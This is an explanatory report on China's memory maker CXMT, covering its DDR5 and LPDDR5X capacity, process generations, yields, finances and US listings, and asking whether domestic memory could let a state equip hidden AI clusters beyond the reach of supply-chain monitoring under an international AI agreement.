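# CXMT and China's Domestic LPDDR and DDR5: Could Home-Made Memory Equip Hidden AI Clusters?

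## Why would an AI agreement watch memory chips, and why does CXMT matter to it?

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the short-term working memory of phones, personal computers and servers. Memory entered the debate over international AI agreements because the processors that train and run large AI models need a great deal of it. Three companies, all with headquarters outside China, make nearly all of the specialised kind that those processors normally use. Inspectors who could monitor those three companies would have a fair idea of how much AI hardware the world was adding. A state that makes its own memory might be able to avoid this monitoring. Whether it could depends first on what memory does inside an AI system and how the kinds of DRAM differ.

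### What memory does in an AI system

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. While the model runs, the weights sit in DRAM, and an AI accelerator (a processor built for matrix arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) reads them, combines them with the user's input and writes results back. Training involves the same reads and writes, but the weights keep changing.

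Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide running a language model into two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training, and its arithmetic speed is often the limit. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on the one before it and requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed becomes the limit. By their figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory speed rose only 17-fold.

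AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares an accelerator's memory to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt in one. The size of the stockroom corresponds to capacity, which engineers give in gigabytes (GB). Makers usually quote a single piece of memory in gigabits, and eight bits make a byte, so a 24-gigabit piece holds 3 GB. The speed of the belt corresponds to bandwidth, the amount of data that the processor can move to and from memory each second. To find it, multiply the transfer rate of each data line by the number of lines (the bus width) and divide by eight to turn bits into bytes:

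bandwidth in GB/s = transfer rate in gigabits per second × bus width in bits ÷ 8

One stack of HBM3, the memory generation used in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, has a top speed of 6.4 × 1,024 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s.

### Four kinds of DRAM

All the main kinds of DRAM use the same basic memory cell. They differ in how many wires connect them to the processor and how close they are to it.

| Kind | Bus width | Packaging | Main use |
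|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 64 bits per module | Separate chips on a plug-in module, reached through the motherboard | Servers and PCs |
| LPDDR5X | Commonly 64 bits per package | Low-power chips, usually soldered close to the processor | Phones, laptops, some AI chips |
| GDDR | 32 bits per chip, with several chips per processor | Chips soldered around the processor on the same board | Graphics cards |
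| HBM | 1,024 bits per stack, 2,048 from HBM4 on | Dies stacked vertically and mounted beside the processor | AI training chips |

DDR5 and LPDDR5X are commodity DRAM, standardised products for the mass market. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves data faster than they do, mostly because its connection is wider. Ma and Patterson compare an HBM4 stack, a DDR5 module and a module of LPDDR5 (the slightly older version of LPDDR5X), all running at 6.4 gigabits per second on each line. The stack delivers 1,638 GB/s and each module 51 GB/s. If a model's weights fill 48 GB and the processor must read all of them for each step of its answer, one such stack could supply them in about 0.03 seconds, while one DDR5 module would need nearly a second. A designer can narrow the gap by wiring many modules to one processor, but this takes more space, power and connections.

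The two kinds of commodity memory differ in power use. At equal bandwidth, the LPDDR5 module in that comparison draws 3 watts and the DDR5 module draws 12, though the DDR5 module also holds four times as much data (64 GB versus 16 GB).

To fit more than a thousand lines into a small space, an HBM maker stacks DRAM dies and links them with tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A packaging plant then mounts the stack beside the accelerator's logic die, which does the computing, on a slab of silicon called an interposer. This work is costly, and AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. Ma and Patterson found that the price per gigabyte of HBM rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026.

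The cost depends a lot on yield. Memory factories, or fabs, make DRAM on silicon wafers, normally 300 mm across, and state their capacity in wafers per month. Each wafer holds hundreds of identical rectangular dies, which the maker cuts apart and tests. Yield is the share that works. Company claims do not always account for it. When CXMT announced in September 2026 that a new process gave at least 50 percent more gross dies per wafer, Reuters' *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* noted that gross dies include defective ones. To use invented numbers, a wafer of 1,000 dies at 16 gigabits (2 GB) each and a yield of 80 percent would give 800 × 2 = 1,600 GB of usable memory.

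Stacking compounds the losses because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each die in a stack of twelve had a 98 percent chance of bonding soundly (again an invented figure), only about 78 percent of the stacks would work. A company can therefore make ordinary DRAM well and still struggle with HBM.

### The supply chain as a checkpoint

Any agreement to limit AI development needs a way for one government to check that another is complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect inspectors to do better by tracking AI chips than by searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

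*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how hard it is to find AI computing sites of different sizes, using the computing power of one H100 chip as the unit. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building, so satellites can usually pick it out. At 1,000, the cooling plant resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

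Tracking new chips relieves much of this burden. If inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building, they need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can be diverted afterwards. If some accelerators came from an untracked source, inspectors would have to resume searching for buildings.

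A verified supply chain would consist of the producers and shipments that an agreement's inspectors can count and follow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes monitoring key materials and components, keeping a registry of what chipmakers produce and sell, and recording who holds each high-performance chip afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes an illustrative treaty text that would monitor AI chips starting with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies.

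Nothing like this exists today. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. Existing government agreements cover less. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains against coercion, disruption, theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China did not sign it. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's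 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Advocates of such a system favor starting with memory, partly because so few companies make the relevant kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to AI Frontiers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production. Koopmanschap and Barten count these three companies among the bottlenecks that make monitoring feasible, along with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues had already argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the concentration of advanced chipmaking makes computing power easier to detect and to deny. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration a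 "governance asset" and urges governments to preserve it by restricting the spread of chipmaking equipment.

HBM is also hard to copy because of the stacking and yield problems described above. Scher and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". They note that China's emerging domestic chain already produces some notable AI chips, but they still think monitoring seems feasible.

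HBM can also be counted. It leaves the factory as a separate part, and each model of accelerator takes a known number of stacks, so counting the stacks shows the maximum number of accelerators that anyone can build with them. Analysts already reason this way about US export controls. Before US restrictions on HBM sales to China took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled about 13 million stacks from Samsung. AI Frontiers estimated that this is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each. An inspector could do the same calculation, provided that accelerators need HBM and that the HBM comes from companies under inspection.

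### CXMT and the argument about hidden clusters

CXMT began in 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, with money from the city and provincial governments and from China's national chip fund. The Straits Times' *What is CXMT, and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* puts the combined holding of state-owned shareholders at 36.29 percent before the company listed in Shanghai in July 2026. It describes CXMT as a response to China's reliance on foreign memory, a strategic vulnerability as the United States and its allies tighten export controls. CXMT is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives its share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as 9 percent, behind Samsung (38 percent), SK Hynix (29 percent) and Micron (21 percent). Most of its business is commodity DRAM. By the start of 2026 it was also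 making an early generation of HBM, but success there would be a separate problem for inspectors, because the argument in this report depends only on commodity DRAM.

The worry is a hidden cluster, meaning an undeclared group of AI accelerators large enough to matter to an agreement. How large that is depends on the agreement. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a size far too small for satellites to detect. The locations of CXMT's fabs are public, but some of their memory could be sent secretly to such a cluster. Arms-control specialists use the term diversion for sending part of a declared factory's output to an undeclared use. The argument has four premises.

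1. Useful AI accelerators can run on LPDDR or DDR5. They may be slower than accelerators with HBM, as long as they can still do the training or the running of models that an agreement sets out to limit.
2. China makes enough of this memory at home, without the monitored suppliers. "Enough" means enough for clusters of the size in question, after whatever share the state is willing to take from phones, PCs and ordinary servers.
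3. The processors and other parts can also be had unseen. A cluster needs logic dies, packaging, networking equipment, power and a building, and each would have to come from sources that inspectors do not follow.
4. Nobody outside would notice the diversion. Neither the missing memory nor any other trace of the transfer would give it away.

If all four hold, inspectors who monitored only the major memory suppliers would miss such clusters, however carefully they counted HBM.

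The first two premises are matters of degree, since a small surplus of memory or a slow accelerator might support a hidden cluster of 100 H100-equivalents but not one of 10,000. The third matters most to the design of an agreement, because if China cannot get the processors unseen, inspectors could lose track of memory entirely and still find the cluster through its logic dies. If the fourth failed, the diversion would be exposed even if the other premises held.

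The conclusion is about what a state could do. There is no public evidence that CXMT supplies a hidden cluster. No agreement is in force, so there is currently no declaration that China could leave such a cluster out of.

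## How much DDR5 and LPDDR5X does CXMT make, and how good is it?

Whether China makes enough memory without the monitored suppliers depends mostly on CXMT, because no other Chinese company yet makes DDR5 or LPDDR5X in volume. In late 2026 CXMT ran three fabs with a combined capacity of roughly 300,000 wafers a month. Its chips run at mainstream speeds, but it gets less memory from each wafer than its larger rivals do.

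CXMT had no DRAM technology when it began in 2016. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traces its first designs to Qimonda, a German maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's DRAM patents in December 2019, and its managers once claimed to hold about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also recruited engineers from Qimonda, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. CXMT's first product, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, came out in September 2019, according to the *上市保荐书* (2025), a recommendation that the investment bank CICC filed with the Shanghai exchange as a sponsor of CXMT's listing.

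### Wafers per month

In that filing, CICC counts three 300 mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing and ranks their combined capacity first in China and fourth in the world. The wafer counts below are estimates from analysts and reporters.

Maruccia, in *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*, reports estimates from the investment analysts at Citrini Research that CXMT had capacity for 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and was producing 720,000 a quarter by the end of 2025. The quarterly figure equals 240,000 a month, so the growth is sixfold, not eighteenfold. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 265,000 a month for the end of 2025. Both estimates could be right, because Citrini counted output over a quarter and SemiAnalysis counted capacity at the end of it, while CXMT was still adding machines.

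Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists two CXMT fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing for late 2026, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month. According to the article, the number of fabs comes from filings and company statements, but the capacities rest largely on anonymous reporting.

| Date | Wafers a month | Who gives the figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
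| 2020 | 40,000 | Citrini, via Maruccia | Estimate |
| End of 2025 | 240,000 (720,000 a quarter) | Citrini, via Maruccia | Estimate |
| End of 2025 | 265,000 | Wang and colleagues | Estimate |
| Late 2026 | About 300,000 | Tom's Hardware | Press report, largely from anonymous sources |
| End of 2026 | 350,000 | Wang and colleagues | Forecast |
| End of 2027 | 420,000 | Wang and colleagues | Forecast |
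| End of 2028 | 500,000 | Wang and colleagues | Forecast |
| Undated | Over 600,000 | Tom's Hardware | Press report on planned fabs |
| 2030 | 950,000 | Citrini, via Maruccia | What CXMT "could" reach |

Sources differ on CXMT's forecast capacity at the end of 2026. Maruccia gives a range of 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month, but the German technology site Hartware, describing what looks like the same research, gives 350,000 for CXMT and 375,000 for Micron. Hartware's version fits the other evidence better. Wang and colleagues also forecast 350,000 for CXMT and about 385,000 for Micron, and Li (2026) uses 350,000 for CXMT in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. Samsung and SK Hynix remain well ahead, at about 720,000 and 595,000 in the SemiAnalysis forecast.

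Wang and colleagues attribute only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to HBM, but they expect that number to reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026.

CXMT's growth after 2026 depends on new fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is building fabs in Shanghai and Hefei and is in funding talks for a second fab in Beijing. CXMT planned to start installing tools in Shanghai in the second half of 2026 and to reach volume production there in 2027. Wang and colleagues think the Shanghai site alone could eventually process over 400,000 wafers a month. Shilov (2026) reports in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* that the company's target involves a sixth fab.

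Analysts disagree about how fast CXMT could expand. Hartware reports that CXMT finishes a cleanroom in about 12 months, compared with 21 to 24 for established memory makers. Wang and colleagues doubt it could expand much faster than it does now, because fabs take so long to build. Citrini considers access to advanced equipment the main constraint. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 assume that CXMT can keep getting this equipment, so they are much weaker evidence than the estimates for 2025.

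### Process generations

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Smaller cells let a manufacturer fit more bits on a wafer. The industry names each manufacturing process after a feature size in nanometres (nm), which roughly indicates how small the cells are. CXMT numbers its processes G1 to G5.

Hartware lists G1 at 23 nm and G2 at 18 nm. TechInsights, a firm that cuts chips open and examines them under electron microscopes, has independently measured later generations. Its *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis* covers a die from Powev, a Chinese maker of memory modules. A repost of the results on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, gives a feature size of 16.0 nm for G4 and 18.0 nm for G3, with a G4 cell 20 percent smaller. That reduction is consistent with the feature sizes, since cell area shrinks with the square of the feature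 size and (16.0 ÷ 18.0)² is 0.79. The sources disagree on whether 18 nm belongs to G2, G3 or both.

TechInsights matched CXMT's G4 process to the D1z generation of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which has feature sizes of 15.8 to 16.2 nm. By then those three companies were already making DDR5 on two newer generations, D1a and D1b (12 to 14 nm). They had begun mass production of 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021, and TechInsights put CXMT about three years behind. CICC says in its filing that CXMT's core products and processes have reached an internationally advanced level, but concedes among the risk factors that CXMT's process technology still trails that of the three leaders.

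CXMT has to close this gap without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which the leading memory makers use for some layers of their chips. A lithography machine prints the pattern of each layer onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Export controls prevent CXMT from buying EUV machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm, which cannot print lines fine enough for a modern DRAM cell in one exposure.

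CXMT therefore prints coarse lines and multiplies them. For G5 it uses self-aligned quadruple patterning, which works as follows:

1. The machine prints a set of widely spaced lines.
2. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, which leaves two thin walls where one line stood.
3. It repeats the coating and removal on the walls, so that each original line becomes four.

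CXMT claims a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 11.95 nm for the finest lines in G5. The finished lines are 23.9 nm apart, but the machine only has to print lines 95.6 nm apart, which is well within the reach of DUV. The extra steps needed to produce the finer spacing add cost and can introduce defects. Wang and colleagues note that Micron also made its 1a generation, which they treat as the equivalent of G5, without EUV. They expect both design and fabrication to get harder for CXMT from here on.

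### What G5's "50 percent more dies" means

CXMT announced volume production on G5 in September 2026. TechSpot's *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips* (2026) lists capacitors 45 times as tall as they are wide among the changes. A capacitor needs enough surface area to hold its charge, so makers have to build it taller when its footprint shrinks. TechInsights had expected G5 samples in the second half of 2026, according to a February 2025 article in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. If its announcement is accurate, CXMT beat that schedule.

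The headline claim is at least 50 percent more dies per wafer than on G4. It is easy to misread.

The 11.95 nm figure should be compared with the smallest half-pitch on G4. Jeongdong Choe, a senior technology fellow at TechInsights, told Tom's Hardware that the firm had measured this at 14.8 nm. TechInsights' 16.0 nm figure for G4 is a feature size, not the half-pitch of the finest lines. Going from 14.8 to 11.95 nm is a 19 percent reduction in one direction. If the cell shrank by the same proportion in the other direction, its area would fall to 0.65 of the old one, and a wafer would hold about 1.5 times as many cells. CXMT's two claims are therefore consistent with each other, but that does not show they are true, and Choe said TechInsights had not yet analysed G5.

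CXMT also counts in 8-gigabit dies, whatever size it actually cuts. Its first G5 products are 24-gigabit LPDDR5X dies, which hold 50 percent more than the earlier 16-gigabit dies. A G5 wafer also holds about 1.5 times as many bits as a G4 wafer, so the number of physical dies per wafer stays about the same. Multiplying the two gains together would overstate the increase in bits per wafer.

Finally, the count includes defective dies. As an invented example, suppose a G4 wafer holds 1,000 dies of a given size with a yield of 85 percent, and a G5 wafer holds 1,500. If the G5 yield were 57 percent, both wafers would produce about 850 working dies, and there would be no gain. New processes usually start with low yields and improve, so the real gain in late 2026 was probably smaller than 50 percent.

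CXMT vice president Luo Xiaodong said the company's manufacturing is now level with the most advanced processes in mass production, according to the Russian outlet The Insider, citing Reuters. That looks like an overstatement, because if G5 matches 1a, as Wang and colleagues think, the leaders have since moved on to 1b and 1c. SK Hynix planned to begin shipping memory made on its 1c process in the second half of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

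### Yield, cost and gigabytes

CXMT's yields are not public, and the outside figures conflict. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, relayed a report of DDR5 yields above 90 percent. Wang and colleagues think G4 yields have improved but suspect they are still below the 85 to 90 percent usual for a mature process of that class. They infer this from CXMT's thin profit margins in 2024 and 2025, but that evidence is indirect because other factors also reduced margins. CICC attributed the thin margins to heavy depreciation of new fabs and a scale still too small to spread the cost.

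There is firmer evidence that a CXMT wafer produces less memory than average. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT had about 13 percent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2025 (11 percent in another passage) but shipped only 9 percent of the bits, so its average wafer carried 70 to 80 percent as much memory as the world average. The gap in commodity DRAM must be wider, because the leaders use many of their wafers for HBM, which gives less than a third as many bits per wafer. They also estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30 percent more per bit to make than its three rivals' does.

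Die size allows a rough estimate of CXMT's output in gigabytes. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die on G4 measures 67 square millimetres, according to Hartware. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 1,055 such dies, or about 970 after excluding incomplete ones at the edge. Each die holds 2 GB. At a yield of 85 percent, one wafer would give about 1,650 GB of usable memory, and 300,000 wafers a month would give about 500 million GB, or half an exabyte.

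This estimate is probably too high for 2026 because it assumes that every wafer carries G4 DDR5. Some carry HBM or older products with fewer bits, and CXMT's yield may be lower than assumed. The total will rise as more lines convert to G5. Still, CXMT's monthly output is most likely in the hundreds of millions of gigabytes.

### The products

CXMT's main products are now the kinds of memory this report covers. Engineers measure their speed in megatransfers per second (MT/s), or millions of bits per second on each data line.

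Tom's Hardware's *China's banned memory maker CXMT unveils surprising new chipmaking capabilities* covered 16- and 24-gigabit DDR5 chips rated at 8,000 MT/s. The reporter noted that nobody knew how quickly CXMT could raise production. By July 2026, Hartware was reporting that CXMT had confirmed deliveries of the 16-gigabit version at that speed. The 24-gigabit chips were also in mass production, but ran at about 6,000 MT/s. By the formula in the previous section, a standard 64-bit module delivers 64 GB/s at 8,000 MT/s and 48 GB/s at 6,000.

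In October 2025, CXMT said it had been mass-producing LPDDR5X at 8,533 and 9,600 MT/s since May and was sending a 10,667 MT/s version to customers for trials, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Confirms LPDDR5X Mass Production Began in May* (2025). Hartware listed the 10,667 version as in production by July 2026 and said it was mainly for smartphones and AI accelerators. CXMT sells LPDDR5X in packages of 12, 16 and 24 GB and on plug-in modules of 16 and 32 GB. At 9,600 MT/s, a package with a 64-bit bus delivers about 77 GB/s.

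CXMT's newest product is LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X. On 29 August 2026 it announced mass production for a Xiaomi folding phone. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) gives a peak rate of 12,800 MT/s and a capacity of up to 16 GB. China Daily is a state newspaper, and the chip's use in one phone model does not show how many CXMT can make.

| Product | Top speed | Die size | Status |
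|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, 16 gigabits | 8,000 MT/s | 67 mm² | Deliveries confirmed in 2026 |
| DDR5, 24 gigabits | 8,000 MT/s announced, about 6,000 in volume | No figure found | Mass production by July 2026 |
| LPDDR5X, 12 and 16 gigabits | 9,600 MT/s | No figure found | Mass production since May 2025 |
| LPDDR5X, 12 and 16 gigabits | 10,667 MT/s | No figure found | Customer trials in October 2025, production by July 2026 |
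| LPDDR5X, 24 gigabits, on G5 | No figure found | No figure found | Mass production announced in September 2026 |
| LPDDR6 | 12,800 MT/s | No figure found | Mass production announced in August 2026 |

Two other CXMT products are not yet in volume production. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT's president expects a DDR5 server module by the end of 2026 that uses a new cell layout called 4F². Today's cells take up 6F², where F is the feature size, so the new layout would cut cell area by a third without finer lines. CXMT also says a product on its sixth-generation process has passed validation as an engineering sample.

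Outside opinion on quality is fairly favourable. Zhang Binlei of the consultancy ZICC judged that CXMT's DDR5 meets mainstream benchmarks but lags in manufacturing process, according to Caixin Global's *China's CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025). Module makers use CXMT's chips in retail products, and TechPowerUp describes kits by the Chinese brand Colorful that match the response times of the three leaders' memory. Server memory is harder to get approved because data-centre operators demand long validation and very low failure rates. Powev says its server modules have entered mass production, according to Liu's *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production*, an article about products built on domestic DDR5. CICC names Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent among CXMT's final customers, so some of China's largest data-centre operators already buy from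 it.

### DDR or LPDDR?

CXMT's filings show its revenue mix shifting quickly from LPDDR toward DDR. According to CICC, DDR rose from 13 percent of revenue from the main business in 2024 to 28 percent in the first half of 2025, while LPDDR fell from 83 to 70 percent. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives 32 percent for DDR and 66 percent for LPDDR for the whole of 2025. With total revenue of 61.8 billion yuan, that implies DDR sales of about 20 billion yuan in 2025, up from 3.2 billion in 2024.

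These shares measure money, not gigabytes. Yicai describes LPDDR as the higher-priced family, so it probably accounts for less than 66 percent of the bits. The shares also combine old and new products, since the DDR family includes DDR4 and the LPDDR family includes LPDDR4X. Liao, in *CXMT IPO*, cites prospectus figures showing that DDR5 rose from 32 to 71 percent of DDR between 2023 and 2025, and LPDDR5 from 52 to 72 percent of LPDDR. Liao calls these market shares, and they seem to describe the whole industry rather than CXMT's own product mix. The 2026 results that Tom's Hardware reports are totals with no breakdown.

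The public record supports only a rough answer. Most of what CXMT sells is low-power memory, and its DDR sales are growing fast from a small base. It is uncertain how many of its wafers carry DDR5 or LPDDR5X, although Wang and colleagues expected G4 to account for most of its output in 2026.

It is also hard to tell from the filings where the memory ends up. According to CICC, CXMT's direct customers are mainly distributors, who sell on to phone and server makers. The five largest direct customers accounted for 60 percent of main-business revenue in the first half of 2025. CXMT told investors in its pre-listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), that AI-related business provided a relatively low share of its revenue from 2023 to 2025.

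### Market share and money

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue was 3.97 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to CICC's calculation from data by the research firm Omdia. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) reports an Omdia figure of 7.67 percent for the fourth quarter. TrendForce estimated the share at 9.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Korea Times gave 9 percent for the third quarter, which suggests that the rise has levelled off, though small differences between such estimates mean little.

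Much of CXMT's revenue growth came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped only 11 percent more bits in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57 percent. Estimating output growth from revenue would therefore give far too high a figure.

As a result, CXMT's shareholders went from a loss of 7.1 billion yuan in 2024 to a profit of 1.9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had revenue of 269.0 billion yuan ($40.0 billion) and a net profit of 132.0 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Part of these profits goes to other investors, because CXMT has two main fab subsidiaries in which it directly owns less than a third of the shares. It controls them through voting agreements with local state-backed shareholders.

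CXMT listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 27 July 2026 at 8.66 yuan a share. TrendForce expected the offering to raise about 57.9 billion yuan. The shares closed 466 percent higher on the first day, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT closes up 466 percent in Shanghai debut*. CXMT designated 29.5 billion yuan for production lines, DRAM technology and research, and the rest as working capital. Its prospectus contains no project dedicated to HBM. CXMT's nine-month profits were more than twice the sum it raised, so it can pay for most of the equipment that suppliers will sell it.

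In its listing announcement, CXMT warned that prices will not keep rising and that a slump could return it to losses. A slump would normally force a company with costs 30 percent above its rivals' to cut back, but the state might keep CXMT's fabs running for strategic reasons. Wang and colleagues describe how Hefei's state investors kept funding the company while it accumulated losses, which still stood at 36.65 billion yuan at the end of 2025.

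### Other Chinese DRAM makers

CXMT's domestic rivals add little DDR5 or LPDDR5X for now. Fujian Jinhua makes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of custom DDR4 on a 25 nm process, and about 90 percent of that output goes to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash storage chips, runs about 5,000 wafers a month of 16-gigabit LPDDR5 for research and testing but does not plan to mass-produce that chip. It has earmarked roughly half the output of its third fab for DRAM and plans to make LPDDR5 at 9,600 MT/s there if a new design qualifies. That fab should process about 50,000 wafers a month by 2027 and eventually 100,000. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company that Huawei reportedly backs, is still building a 28 nm line. Hartware relays a report that the Chinese government is encouraging CXMT to share some of its DRAM know-how with Jinhua, SwaySure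 and XMC, a chipmaker that YMTC used to control. If that happens, inspectors could eventually have several Chinese DRAM makers to watch, but in 2026 the relevant output came almost entirely from CXMT.

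## Which US lists is CXMT on, and what do they do?

The US measures against CXMT so far mostly restrict what the US government buys. In late November 2026, the company was on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" but not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would restrict what CXMT itself can buy. Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law will also stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain its chips. Press reports often call all three "the blacklist", although they apply to different people and forbid different things.

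| Measure | What it forbids | Whom it binds | From when | CXMT's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon contracts with listed companies, and later indirect purchases of their goods | The Defense Department and its contractors | 30 June 2026 (direct), a year later (indirect) | Listed in January 2025 and again in June 2026 |
| Section 5949 procurement ban | Buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC | All federal agencies and their suppliers | 23 December 2027 | Covered by name |
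| Entity List | Sending a listed company US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Exporters and re-exporters | The date of listing | Not listed, though a government committee reportedly approved it in 2025 |

### The Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the annual US defence law for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list each year, until the end of 2030, of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a company qualifies if it has sufficient ties to the Chinese armed forces or is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a civilian ministry, can be enough to make a company a contributor,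 so a company can be listed without selling anything to the armed forces.

The public case against CXMT is one sentence in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It states that CXMT is directly affiliated with MIIT and indirectly affiliated with both MIIT and the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. The notice also finds that Alibaba and Baidu are military-civil fusion contributors, but it makes no such finding for CXMT and does not claim that CXMT supplies memory to the Chinese military. The Pentagon may have other, unpublished reasons.

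A 1260H listing directly affects Pentagon purchasing, but it does not impose sanctions or forbid private companies to trade with the listed firm. According to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, a later law has barred the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and extends the ban to indirect purchases a year after that. According to Morrison Foerster, the Pentagon may also no longer hire contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company.

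The listing can lead to other restrictions. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) calls Section 1260H "principally a disclosure mandate" but warns that other agencies may act on it. Morrison Foerster sees a higher risk that the Treasury will put a 1260H company on a separate list that stops Americans from trading its shares, which would affect CXMT now that it is publicly traded. Exporters may also need to be more careful, because the Commerce Department has treated an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag" that the buyer might be a military user, and some exports to military users require a licence.

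So far none of this has visibly slowed CXMT. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times what it was a year earlier, although much of the rise came from higher memory prices.

### A one-day removal and a lawsuit

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list without CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it the same day without public explanation. The version it released on 8 June was almost identical, and the only notable difference DLA Piper found was that it included the two memory makers.

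On 28 August, CXMT sued the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth and two other officials in the federal district court in Washington. *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect business interests* (Zhang and Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company says the designation was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process. CXMT told the newspaper that it "has no affiliation with the Chinese military" and makes DRAM only for commercial and civilian use.

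RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Hit With Lawsuit Over Pentagon's Stunning Chinese Military Blacklist U-Turn* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. RadarOnline is a tabloid, but it says it obtained the court documents. It reports that the Pentagon's evidence included an advertisement describing CXMT products as "military grade". CXMT says an unauthorised distributor wrote the advertisement and later admitted the mistake. The Pentagon also linked CXMT to MIIT through an industrial area called China Sound Valley, where CXMT says it does not operate. CXMT claims that in June the Pentagon relied largely on information it already had in February, when it decided to remove the company from the list. CXMT also cites press reports that White House officials objected to the removal. No court has tested these claims.

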